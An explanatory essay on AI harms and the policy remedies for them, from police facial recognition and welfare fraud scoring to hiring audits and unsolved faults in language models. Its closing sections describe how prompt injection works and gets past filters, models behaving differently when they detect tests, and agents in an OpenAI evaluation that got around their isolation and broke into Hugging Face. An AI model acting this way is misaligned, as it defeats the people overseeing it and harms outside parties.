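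A quick human check does not solve the problem of false facial recognition matches. Thames Valley Police said that its officers had compared the photographs before the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, in January 2026. He still spent nearly ten hours in custody over a burglary in which another man was the suspect. The software had picked him out because the two men looked alike, so a second comparison of their faces added little.

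Evidence from another source, such as phone records or a witness, is a better check. Detroit agreed in a 2024 settlement that its police would need more than a facial recognition match to get a warrant: they would also need independent evidence. Western Australia does not allow an arrest on a live alert alone. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* proposes that any police force test a case by setting aside the match and asking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime.

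Many police forces have yet to adopt such a rule or follow it. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes officers in Florida treating possible matches as grounds for arrest. In Fargo, North Dakota, a detective sought a warrant for Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, after a false face recognition match, and she then spent six months in jail. In its answer to her lawsuit, the city admitted that its police had no written policy on face recognition and no training in it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. The city denies that the detective relied on the match alone.

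Britain's Information Commissioner's Office found a similar weakness when it audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations. The forces complied with data protection law better when using live cameras than when searching old images. Greater Manchester Police, for example, had no policy for searching the national police database.

### Bans and the ways around them

Bans go further than rules on arrests because they restrict the scanning itself. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited police from using real-time face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, they need a national law that allows it and approval from a court or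 an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours.

This would rule out much of what British police do. The arrests at the Manchester carnival included people wanted for theft, fraud and failing to appear in court, none of which is on the Act's list of serious crimes. But the exceptions require cameras and software to be ready for use, so a government that wanted to abuse live identification would already have the equipment. The ban also covers only live identification, so police can still search recorded footage under looser conditions.

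San Francisco bans police from using face recognition. In August 2026 its police department began a three-year, $198,000 contract for BriefCam, software that condenses thousands of hours of video and can follow a person through it. The city's version has no face recognition, but watchdog groups say it can filter people by traits such as height, gender and race, according to Cybernews' *San Francisco wants to police its people with Israeli-made tech*. The department says that without the software, investigators would have to review footage by hand, which would hamper work against violent crime and organised gangs.

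The purchase may well comply with the ban. A law that bans only one technique lets police get nearly the same result with another, so a ban on tracking people across cameras without a warrant, whatever the technique, would be harder to get around. The timing of a ban also matters. Milwaukee's police have stopped using face recognition, but *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee’s criminal justice* (Blake, 2026) finds that cases involving its past use are still going through the courts.

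### Clearview and the unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. It claims to have more than 60 billion photographs. Legal action against the company has had very different results in the United States and Europe.

Illinois has one of the strongest biometric laws in the United States. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face. People can sue without proving that they lost money, and can claim $1,000 for a negligent breach or $5,000 for a reckless one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about its photo-tagging feature. In a 2022 settlement with the ACLU, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private businesses across the country. In 2024 it settled another case without admitting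 liability, in a deal lawyers valued at more than $50 million, according to TRT World's *Dutch watchdog levies fine on Clearview over 'illegal database' of faces*.

The Illinois law works because millions of potential claimants can make a violation very expensive, and an American company cannot easily ignore an American court. But the law does not apply to government agencies, and Clearview still sells to the police.

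European regulators have fined Clearview nearly €100 million, but the Austrian privacy group noyb says none of it has been collected (TRT World, *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI*, 2025). The company has no EU office for regulators to act against, and it did not contest most of the decisions (CADE, *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*). In October 2025 noyb therefore filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. Austria treats some breaches of data protection law as crimes, so managers who ignore a criminal case would have to stay out of the authorities' reach.

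Clearview did appeal in Britain. British data protection law covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the country, and Clearview argues that its software does not do this. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that the company was still contesting the ICO's fine in October 2026 and said that an order to delete data could end its business. If so, deletion is a much more powerful remedy than a fine, provided a regulator can enforce it.

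A company with offices in Europe may not pay its fines either. Ireland's regulator oversees many of the largest technology companies and has imposed about €4.5 billion in data protection fines, but The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) puts the amount paid at barely €20 million. A court has to confirm each fine before the company owes anything.

### What differential privacy protects

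Engineers can also design systems that reveal less about individuals. The best-known standard is differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Take two databases, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one contains an extra person's record. A method *M* for publishing results is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

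Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*]

and the same holds with the databases swapped. The results therefore look much the same whether or not the person took part. The smaller *ε* is, the stronger the protection.

An old survey trick meets this standard. Researchers want to know how many of 10,000 workers joined an illegal strike. Each worker secretly tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the worker tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A striker then says yes with probability 3/4 and a non-striker with probability 1/4. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one as from the other, so *ε* is ln 3, or about 1.1. If 2,000 workers joined the strike, the researchers expect 3,500 to say yes. They would expect 2,500 even if nobody had joined, so they double the extra 1,000 to get 2,000. But they can't tell whether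 any particular worker went on strike.

In this survey the workers add the randomness themselves, which protects them even from the researchers. More often an organisation collects exact records and adds noise only to the statistics it publishes. That protects people from outsiders who read the statistics, but not from the organisation, its employees or a police force that obtains the records.

Differential privacy suits a transport agency that wants to know how many people use a station. It cannot be used to find one wanted man in the crowd, because it is designed to prevent answers about individuals. An agency that wants to watch individuals has no reason to adopt it unless a law limits the agency to statistics.

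### Identifying people from what they write

Clues in ordinary text can be enough to identify someone without a camera. Someone who posts under a false name may mention their profession one day, their city another and an unusual hobby a month later. Researchers have known for years that language models can infer traits such as location, occupation and income from such remarks. More recently, they have tested whether models can also find the person's name.

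In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn. They removed the direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts and gave the summaries to the agent, which could search the web. It correctly named 226 of the users, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

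A skilled investigator could have used the same clues but would have needed hours for each person. At those prices, a government could try to identify a million accounts for $1 million to $4 million. The success rate would probably be much lower, because people who link their accounts to their real names tend to be less careful than people who are hiding.

The risk of AI identifying people from anonymised interviews seems very uneven, with most of it falling on people who have left a detailed public record. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, all of whom had introduced themselves on Reddit and had web pages about them. The best AI systems named the right person in about 48 per cent of cases. When Wen and Li looked for the people behind 1,250 real, anonymised interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 per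 cent, though they may have missed some because they had no list of the true identities.

The usual defences offer limited protection. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that the models had identified, and at least one model could still identify 85.3 per cent of them. Telling the models to respect privacy cut average accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search, so anyone with access to the search records could see it.

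Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit bulk downloads and that AI companies watch for misuse. They are pessimistic about the second measure because each step, such as summarising a profile or ranking search results, looks like normal use. They also think differential privacy was designed for a different problem, that of protecting structured databases. Its guarantee holds against any attacker, including a language model, but it covers statistics with noise added, and forum posts with that much noise would be unreadable.

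On paper, European law covers more of this harm than the available techniques do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about anyone who can reasonably be identified, given the cost, the time and the available technology. As identification gets cheaper, the law should cover more supposedly anonymous text. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait, such as sexual orientation, deserve the same protection as a direct statement of it. But a victim is unlikely to find out that a stranger ran a search at home, and regulators that struggle to collect fines from Clearview would have to trace thousands of such strangers. Illinois's law doesn't help with text because it covers faces and fingerprints.

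### Can an AI company refuse to help?

Governments can already gather far more records than their staff can read, and language models remove much of that limit. A dispute over using AI for surveillance reached US courts in 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but refused to let its Claude models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic kept its restrictions, the government labelled it a "supply chain risk", which shut it out of defence work.

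Pentagon officials said that commanders could not rely on a model that might decline a lawful task during an operation. Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative opinion column. Business Today's *DC appeals court Pentagon blacklist against AI startup Anthropic* reports that Undersecretary Emil Michael also objected to private companies inserting their opinions into the chain of command. Voters cannot remove a supplier's management as they can a government.

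Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military must make operational decisions. In NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he describes the two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use. This partly answers the complaint, since a buyer who knows the limits in advance can plan around them, but it does less to address the worry about unexpected refusals.

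The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the designation under one statute, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had no real fear of sabotage (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). A month later a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a more broadly worded statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security work (AP, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

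Whoever wins, a supplier's terms are a weak limit on surveillance. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another vendor. Terms that allow "all lawful purposes" also protect people only as well as the law does. For example, American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model that can connect scattered records makes such data much more revealing.

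The EFF supported Anthropic in court but does not want privacy to depend on contract negotiations between a company and the military. In an article reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire as *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, the EFF calls on Congress to pass statutory safeguards instead. A statute would bind every agency it named, whichever company supplied the model, and would address the Pentagon's objection that private firms should not be making the rules.

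## Why do harms persist where remedies exist?

Hospitals know how to retrain a risk score on illness instead of cost, and police forces know how to demand independent evidence before an arrest. Many of them still don't do it. When people know how to reduce a harm and it continues anyway, at least one of four other things is usually missing:

- a duty to act, because no rule makes anyone look for the harm or correct it;
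- the capacity to check, because the responsible body lacks the staff, data or powers to find out what is going on;
- an incentive to comply, because breaking the rule costs less than following it;
- political will, because the people who could make or enforce a rule decide not to.

More inspectors won't help where there is no rule to enforce, and a stricter rule won't help if nobody checks.

### The test Rotterdam did not run

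From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a predictive model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients a year, and some investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived in a home.

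Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and found that it already contained a script to test for bias. The script checked whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the highest-scoring tenth. But the city's handbook for data scientists did not mention the script, and Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used it. Dutch law prohibited direct and indirect discrimination, but that prohibition alone does not require a named official to run a test every year and act on the result.

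Rotterdam's account is not entirely consistent. The city also said that it suspended the model after "similar internal assessments" found bias that the city could not remove. An article on the Pulitzer Center website gives another reason, a critical ethical review commissioned by the Dutch government. Both may have contributed. By the time of the suspension, the city had been using the model for about four years to choose people to investigate.

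The city also lost fairly little by stopping. The model was only 50 per cent better than random selection at predicting fraud, according to the city's own evaluation. If random checks found problems in 10 cases out of 100, for example, checks on people the model selected would find them in about 15.

### Thirteen million scores without an audit

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has scored claimants since 2010, and its system covers more than 13 million households. Its director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed to Le Monde that the agency had never audited any of its models for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*.

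Lighthouse and Le Monde tested the version of the model used from 2014 to 2020. A family with a stable income had an average risk score of 0.33, while a person who worked and received disability benefits averaged 0.66. Most of the people CNAF flags score at least 0.6. The journalists lacked the data to compare wrongful flags between groups, so these averages do not prove that the model treats disabled people unfairly.

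CNAF could have used its training data to check how often its model wrongly flagged disabled claimants or single parents. The data came from an annual survey of randomly chosen households, which made it much better suited to this check than Amsterdam's sample, which depended on whom caseworkers already suspected.

The agency may have had little reason to look. Its model has triggered more than 700,000 investigations since 2019, which have recovered about €604 million. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged households had to repay nothing, but an agency can easily count the money it recovers and overlook the distress a needless home visit causes.

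CNAF answered that its variables were statistically justified and that it used them "without discriminatory intent". It gave no evidence for the first claim, and a lack of intent does not rule out indirect discrimination. It also pointed out that some investigations find the agency owes the claimant money, which happened in 17 per cent of the cases its model started.

Fifteen organisations challenged the algorithm before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on grounds of data protection and discrimination. Ten more joined them in January 2026, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a group that campaigned for access to the code. If the coalition wins, it will mean that CNAF was legally required to change its system all along and that nobody enforced this duty for more than a decade.

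### What New York asks of employers

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use to screen applicants or choose people for promotion. Since July 2023, these employers have had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. But New York City's law allows the employer to publish the 0.7 and keep using the tool, and the city's guidance confirms this, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

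Few employers publish audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

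These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore have different duties even if they use identical software, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, consider its tool exempt, or be ignoring the law, and outsiders can't tell which. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

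Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law also led some employers to avoid the tools, even without enforcement. If so, that could be a success or a failure, depending on whether the people who took over the screening were fairer than the tools.

### Who checks the audits?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The comptroller's staff had phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. They also found at least 17 potential violations in 32 companies' published audits, in which the department had found only one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased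 risk for employers* (2026).

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had already posted an audit. The department was therefore checking employers that had made at least some effort to comply, and could learn little about those that had made none.

The department blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied on complaints to detect non-compliance, and most of the test complaints were misrouted. It also did not use all the resources it had, since staff had not followed the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints.

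*Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to start investigations itself, but the comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. If the comptroller is right, the city could begin proactive enforcement now. Otherwise, the council would have to amend the law first.

The city has a similar weakness with its own software. City & State (2026) reports that New York relies on its agencies to disclose which AI tools they use.

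### When silence is cheaper

An employer that breaks Local Law 144 faces a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost up to $547,500. But if the employer thinks it has only a 1 per cent chance of being caught, the expected cost is less than $5,500.

Obeying the law can be risky because a company that publishes an impact ratio of 0.7 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, which could cost far more than the fine. A company can avoid producing this evidence by never commissioning an audit. This might help explain why nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported ratios above 0.8, although those tools may really have been fairly even-handed.

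Legislators could create a safe harbour that gives employers who publish a bad audit result a limited time to fix the tool before anyone can use the audit against them in court. This would make publishing less risky, but applicants who had already missed out on a job because of the tool would have to wait for compensation or go without it.

Private lawsuits create a different incentive. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had made more than 150 applications through Workday's recruitment software alleged that the software discriminated against older applicants. Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers rather than suppliers like Workday, even though suppliers usually hold the training data an auditor would need. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated screening to Workday and made it their agent. In May 2025 the court conditionally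 allowed an age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of a wider group of applicants, according to the National Law Review's *AI Employment Law*.

Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. But a supplier that faces claims from its customers' applicants has a good reason to test its product, and a court can order it to hand over records that no student investigator could get. Lawsuits are slow, however (this one began in 2023), and many rejected applicants will never suspect that software turned them down.

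### Washington retreats and some states advance

Most of these bias audits look for what American lawyers call disparate impact. A practice that disadvantages one group can be illegal even if nobody meant it to, unless the employer shows that the practice is necessary for the job and that no less discriminatory alternative would do. This matters for software because applicants would struggle to prove that a scoring formula was meant to discriminate.

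In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That December the Justice Department ended this kind of liability for organisations that receive federal funding. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, withdrew its guidance on AI in 2025, according to Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026). The statutes still apply to automated decisions, so workers can sue, but they can expect less help from the government.

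The president's order argued that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to balance their staff by race to avoid lawsuits. An employer could indeed satisfy a crude 0.8 threshold with a quota. The objection is much weaker when a company can switch to an equally accurate but less discriminatory model.

Some states have instead strengthened protections against discrimination. New York wrote disparate impact into its human rights law in December 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

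Colorado acted first but backed down before its law took effect. The 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. In April xAI sued, arguing among other things that a duty to avoid unequal outcomes forced it to build the state's ideology into its products. The federal Justice Department joined the case, its first intervention against a state AI law. The court suspended enforcement at the request of all sides, including Colorado's attorney general, as the National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) recounts. In May the state replaced the law before any judge had ruled on xAI's argument.

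Colorado's replacement AI law drops the duty of care, the annual impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). It requires companies to tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, such as one about a job or a loan. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days, let the person correct inaccurate personal data and offer a human review where "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the software.

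These rights could help someone whose income the software got wrong. They are less useful against bias, because bias usually shows up only across hundreds of decisions and a rejected applicant sees just one. Colorado abandoned the impact assessments, which were the part of the law most likely to reveal bias.

The new law does not cover welfare offices. Colorado's Department of Law has said that the law does not apply to state and local governments, although the department encourages them to comply voluntarily, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). A Colorado city that used a model like Rotterdam's would therefore have no duty under this law even to tell people about it.

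Colorado adopted its detailed rules on 19 November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A federal court order still temporarily restricts enforcement, as the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports.

### Europe's postponement and the case for delay

The European Union kept most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but postponed them in 2026. The duties for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits move from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, move from August 2027 to August 2028. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that show companies how to comply were late. It also wanted to reduce compliance costs.

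There is a reasonable case for this. The Act requires, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy. Without a standard, a company has to guess what an inspector will accept, and a small company is less able to afford a wrong guess. It may spend money on documents that turn out to be useless, or give up a tool that was fairer than its staff.

American businesses make a similar argument about Colorado's rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents the companies that would have to pay to comply. He complains that the state has published no estimate of the costs, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. He argues that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" is no substitute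 because it does not bind future decisions. His concern about timing is reasonable, since Colorado adopted its rules only six weeks before the law takes effect.

Delay can also increase uncertainty. Companies that prepared early for Colorado's 2024 law set up impact assessment programmes for a statute that never took effect. Next time, they may wait to see whether the law will take effect before they prepare.

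A staged start may avoid the worst of both. Suppose lenders make 100 wrongful rejections a month. A hasty rule would prevent 20 of them, and a better rule, available after 16 months, would prevent 50. These are the totals over four years:

| Policy | Wrongful rejections prevented |
|---|---|
| Hasty rule now, never improved | 960 |
| No rule for 16 months, then the better one | 1,600 |
| Hasty rule now, replaced after 16 months | 1,920 |

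With these invented numbers, the best option is to start now and improve the rule later, though waiting is better than being stuck with a bad rule. The advantage of starting now would shrink if companies had to pay twice to adapt. Crenshaw suggests staged dates as a fallback, with the most important obligations coming first. European legislators could similarly have required public bodies to run and publish simple comparisons between groups before the full standards were finished.

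### Are standards late because the science is missing?

If nobody knows how to measure what the law requires, the European delay is partly due to missing research, which would weaken the claim that existing knowledge is enough.

Experience in New York suggests that many of the difficulties are ordinary. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* lists the problems Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) met while building a compliance tool for their auditing firm, including what data an audit needs, how reliable the data are, and which groups the audit covers.

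A standard needs a rule for small groups, for example, and any statistician could write one. New York's audits cover combinations of race and sex, so some groups can be very small. Suppose each applicant has a 30 per cent chance of advancing, whatever their group. In a group of 10, there is a 38 per cent chance that two or fewer will advance, which would put the impact ratio at 0.67 or lower by luck alone. In a group of 1,000, the chance of a ratio below 0.8 is less than one in 10,000.

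It also needs a limit on how large a gap is acceptable. Setting that limit, like choosing between measures of fairness, is a value judgement, and a committee can argue over it for years even when no scientific result is missing.

It is difficult to test whether a hiring tool picks the best candidates because an employer, like a bank, has no results for the people it rejected. A large language model that sorts CVs may also respond differently to small changes in wording, and no list of test cases covers everything applicants might write. The standards committees may therefore need new research for some general-purpose systems. Comparing rejection rates for a conventional scoring model doesn't depend on that research, so it shouldn't be postponed for that reason.

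### Is a political obstacle easier to remove?

On one reading, these cases support Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's 2023 argument. Rotterdam had the test in its own code, CNAF had a random sample, and New York's inspectors had a workbook. None of them was waiting for a scientific discovery, so their failures do not refute the argument.

On another reading, the argument is too optimistic. If an agency can't or won't apply a remedy, a rejected applicant is no better off than if nobody had invented it. The timing of political change can also be as hard to predict as that of a breakthrough. In 2024, a supporter of Colorado's law could reasonably have expected a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination to be in force by February 2026, but the duty never took effect.

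The second reading is right about the forecast, but political obstacles, unlike scientific ones, vary from place to place. Nobody can use a method that hasn't been discovered, but political will can exist in Illinois even when it is missing in Washington. Amsterdam tested its welfare model for bias while CNAF did not, and the groups suing CNAF did not need the agency's permission. People can usually make some progress somewhere, even if they can't say when it will reach a particular city.

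Anyone ranking AI harms by how easy they are to reduce should therefore consider how likely institutions are to adopt each remedy, as well as how well it works in a test. For example, if only one in ten comparable health systems adopted the corrected health algorithm, its 84 per cent reduction in bias would average about 8 per cent across all of them. In that case, a funder would probably do more good by paying for inspectors and lawyers than by paying for a slightly better algorithm.

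## Which present harms still lack a reliable technical fix?

A hospital can make its risk score fairer by copying a tested correction, but several common faults in general-purpose models have only partial remedies, however much a company is willing to spend. Language models state falsehoods confidently. They follow instructions hidden in documents that a user only wanted them to summarise. They flatter people, and sometimes respond harmfully to those who are unwell. When they work as agents, they sometimes do things that nobody authorised.

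Governments at a 2023 summit commissioned a scientific review of such problems, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), reported that no known method gave strong assurance against harm from general-purpose AI. Its experts disagreed about whether larger models and refinements of known techniques would solve problems such as factual inaccuracy, or whether research breakthroughs would be needed.

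*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Developers can therefore make failures less common but can't rule them out, and how much this matters depends on the use.

### When is 99.9 per cent good enough?

A chatbot that gives an acceptable answer 99.9 per cent of the time still fails 1,000 times a day if it handles one million interactions daily. Those failures don't need fixing if people are asking it to name their cats, but they could kill people if pharmacists are asking it for children's doses. A second check that caught 99 per cent of the wrong doses would leave ten a day, which may still be too many.

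Agents pose a further problem because they take many steps, and one bad step can ruin the task. The table is based on the assumptions that steps fail independently and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

| Steps in the task | Chance of no failure if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time | Chance of no failure if each step succeeds 99.99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% |
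| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90.5% |

Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so these figures are too pessimistic for many tasks. But the figures show why a model that seems reliable in conversation can be unreliable when it works alone for hours.

Showing that a failure is rare also takes many tests. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure. Even these results mean little unless the tests resemble real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind won't show how it behaves in real use.

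### Confident false statements

A language model learns which words tend to follow others. It learns many facts this way, because true statements about well-known subjects appear repeatedly in its training data. But an obscure fact, such as the cargo of a particular ship, may not appear at all. The model can still produce a sentence that names a plausible cargo, and that sentence reads just like one the training data supports.

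Scoring can make this worse. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who select models by such scores will favour models that guess. If the test instead deducts a point for each wrong answer, the same guess averages −0.6 points, so the model scores higher by saying "I don't know".

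Changing the scoring requires no new science. Giving the model reliable documents and asking it to cite them also requires none, and is probably the most useful remedy for factual work. Readers can then check the sources, although the model may still misread a document or cite one that doesn't support its answer.

A model can also decline to answer when it is unsure. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. If it instead declined the 150 it was least sure of, and would have got 80 of those wrong, it would give only 20 false answers but withhold 70 correct ones. The gain depends on how well the model's confidence predicts whether it is right, and no known method makes that prediction perfect. Bengio and colleagues describe progress in some areas, but they found that leading systems still give false information at times and do worse in languages that are rare in their training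 data. They leave open whether these shortcomings will disappear by 2030.

### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in material an AI assistant is asked to process. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a sentence telling the assistant to do something else. A person would recognise that sentence as part of the page, but a language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the page as one sequence of tokens, and it has learned to follow instructions wherever they occur in it.

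Programmers found a dependable remedy for a similar weakness in older software. A well-written database program keeps commands apart from data, so a surname that looks like a command can't delete anyone's account. Language models have no equally firm boundary between the two. Developers can train a model to put its owner's instructions ahead of text from a web page, and they can add filters for suspicious passages, but both measures rely on recognising patterns, so an attacker can keep trying new wording to get past them.

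Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that attackers succeed about 50 per cent of the time when they get ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of working, the safeguards would be stopping about 93 per cent of attempts, yet an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows how safeguards can block most individual attempts and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

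Bengio and his co-authors recommend layers of safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. If three filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and do so independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, 100 in 1,000 get through, and the second and third filters add nothing. Filters built from similar models may well miss many of the same attacks. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded that sophisticated attackers could still get around the available safeguards, and that developers often applied them inconsistently.

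### Flattery and vulnerable users

Unlike the other faults, flattery may please the user. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The conversation can add to the effect, because each reply builds on everything written so far. If a man has spent an hour explaining that his neighbours are spying on him, the most natural reply may be to help him collect evidence. A similar tendency to go along with the user can be dangerous when someone is thinking about suicide.

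Developers can mitigate this by training on replies that clinicians consider helpful instead of those that users enjoy. They can also run a separate program that looks for signs of distress and, if it finds them, shows a helpline number or passes the conversation to a more cautious model. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations involve someone in danger, and the program catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. It catches 900, misses 100, and wrongly flags almost 10,000. So many false alarms would have been unacceptable for Amsterdam's welfare office, but they are much easier to accept here because an unneeded helpline number does little harm. If every flag ended the conversation or sent police to someone's home, the company would need to be far more selective.

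The 100 people whom the program misses still have no protection, and developers have trouble finding out how well the other 900 fare. Unlike a false statement about a ship's cargo, which is wrong as soon as the model makes it, a supportive reply may be good for one person and bad for another. The damage may appear only after weeks of conversation, and the company can't see what is happening in the user's life.

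Bengio and colleagues report that companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show increased loneliness and less social contact. The evidence doesn't show whether the apps are isolating these people or whether people who are becoming isolated are turning to the apps. Even a small share of so many users can be a lot of people. For example, 1 per cent of 20 million users would be 200,000.

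### From a future risk to a present harm

Agents can do more damage than chatbots because they act without waiting for someone to read their output. Until recently, though, their incompetence offered some protection. TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes the February 2026 safety report as calling fully autonomous attacks "limited", because agents lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. The report covered evidence published up to December 2025, and it was out of date by July.

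That month OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had supposedly cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions through an internal software service, which they turned into a shared message board. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information about the test. OpenAI had never intended to release the main model involved.

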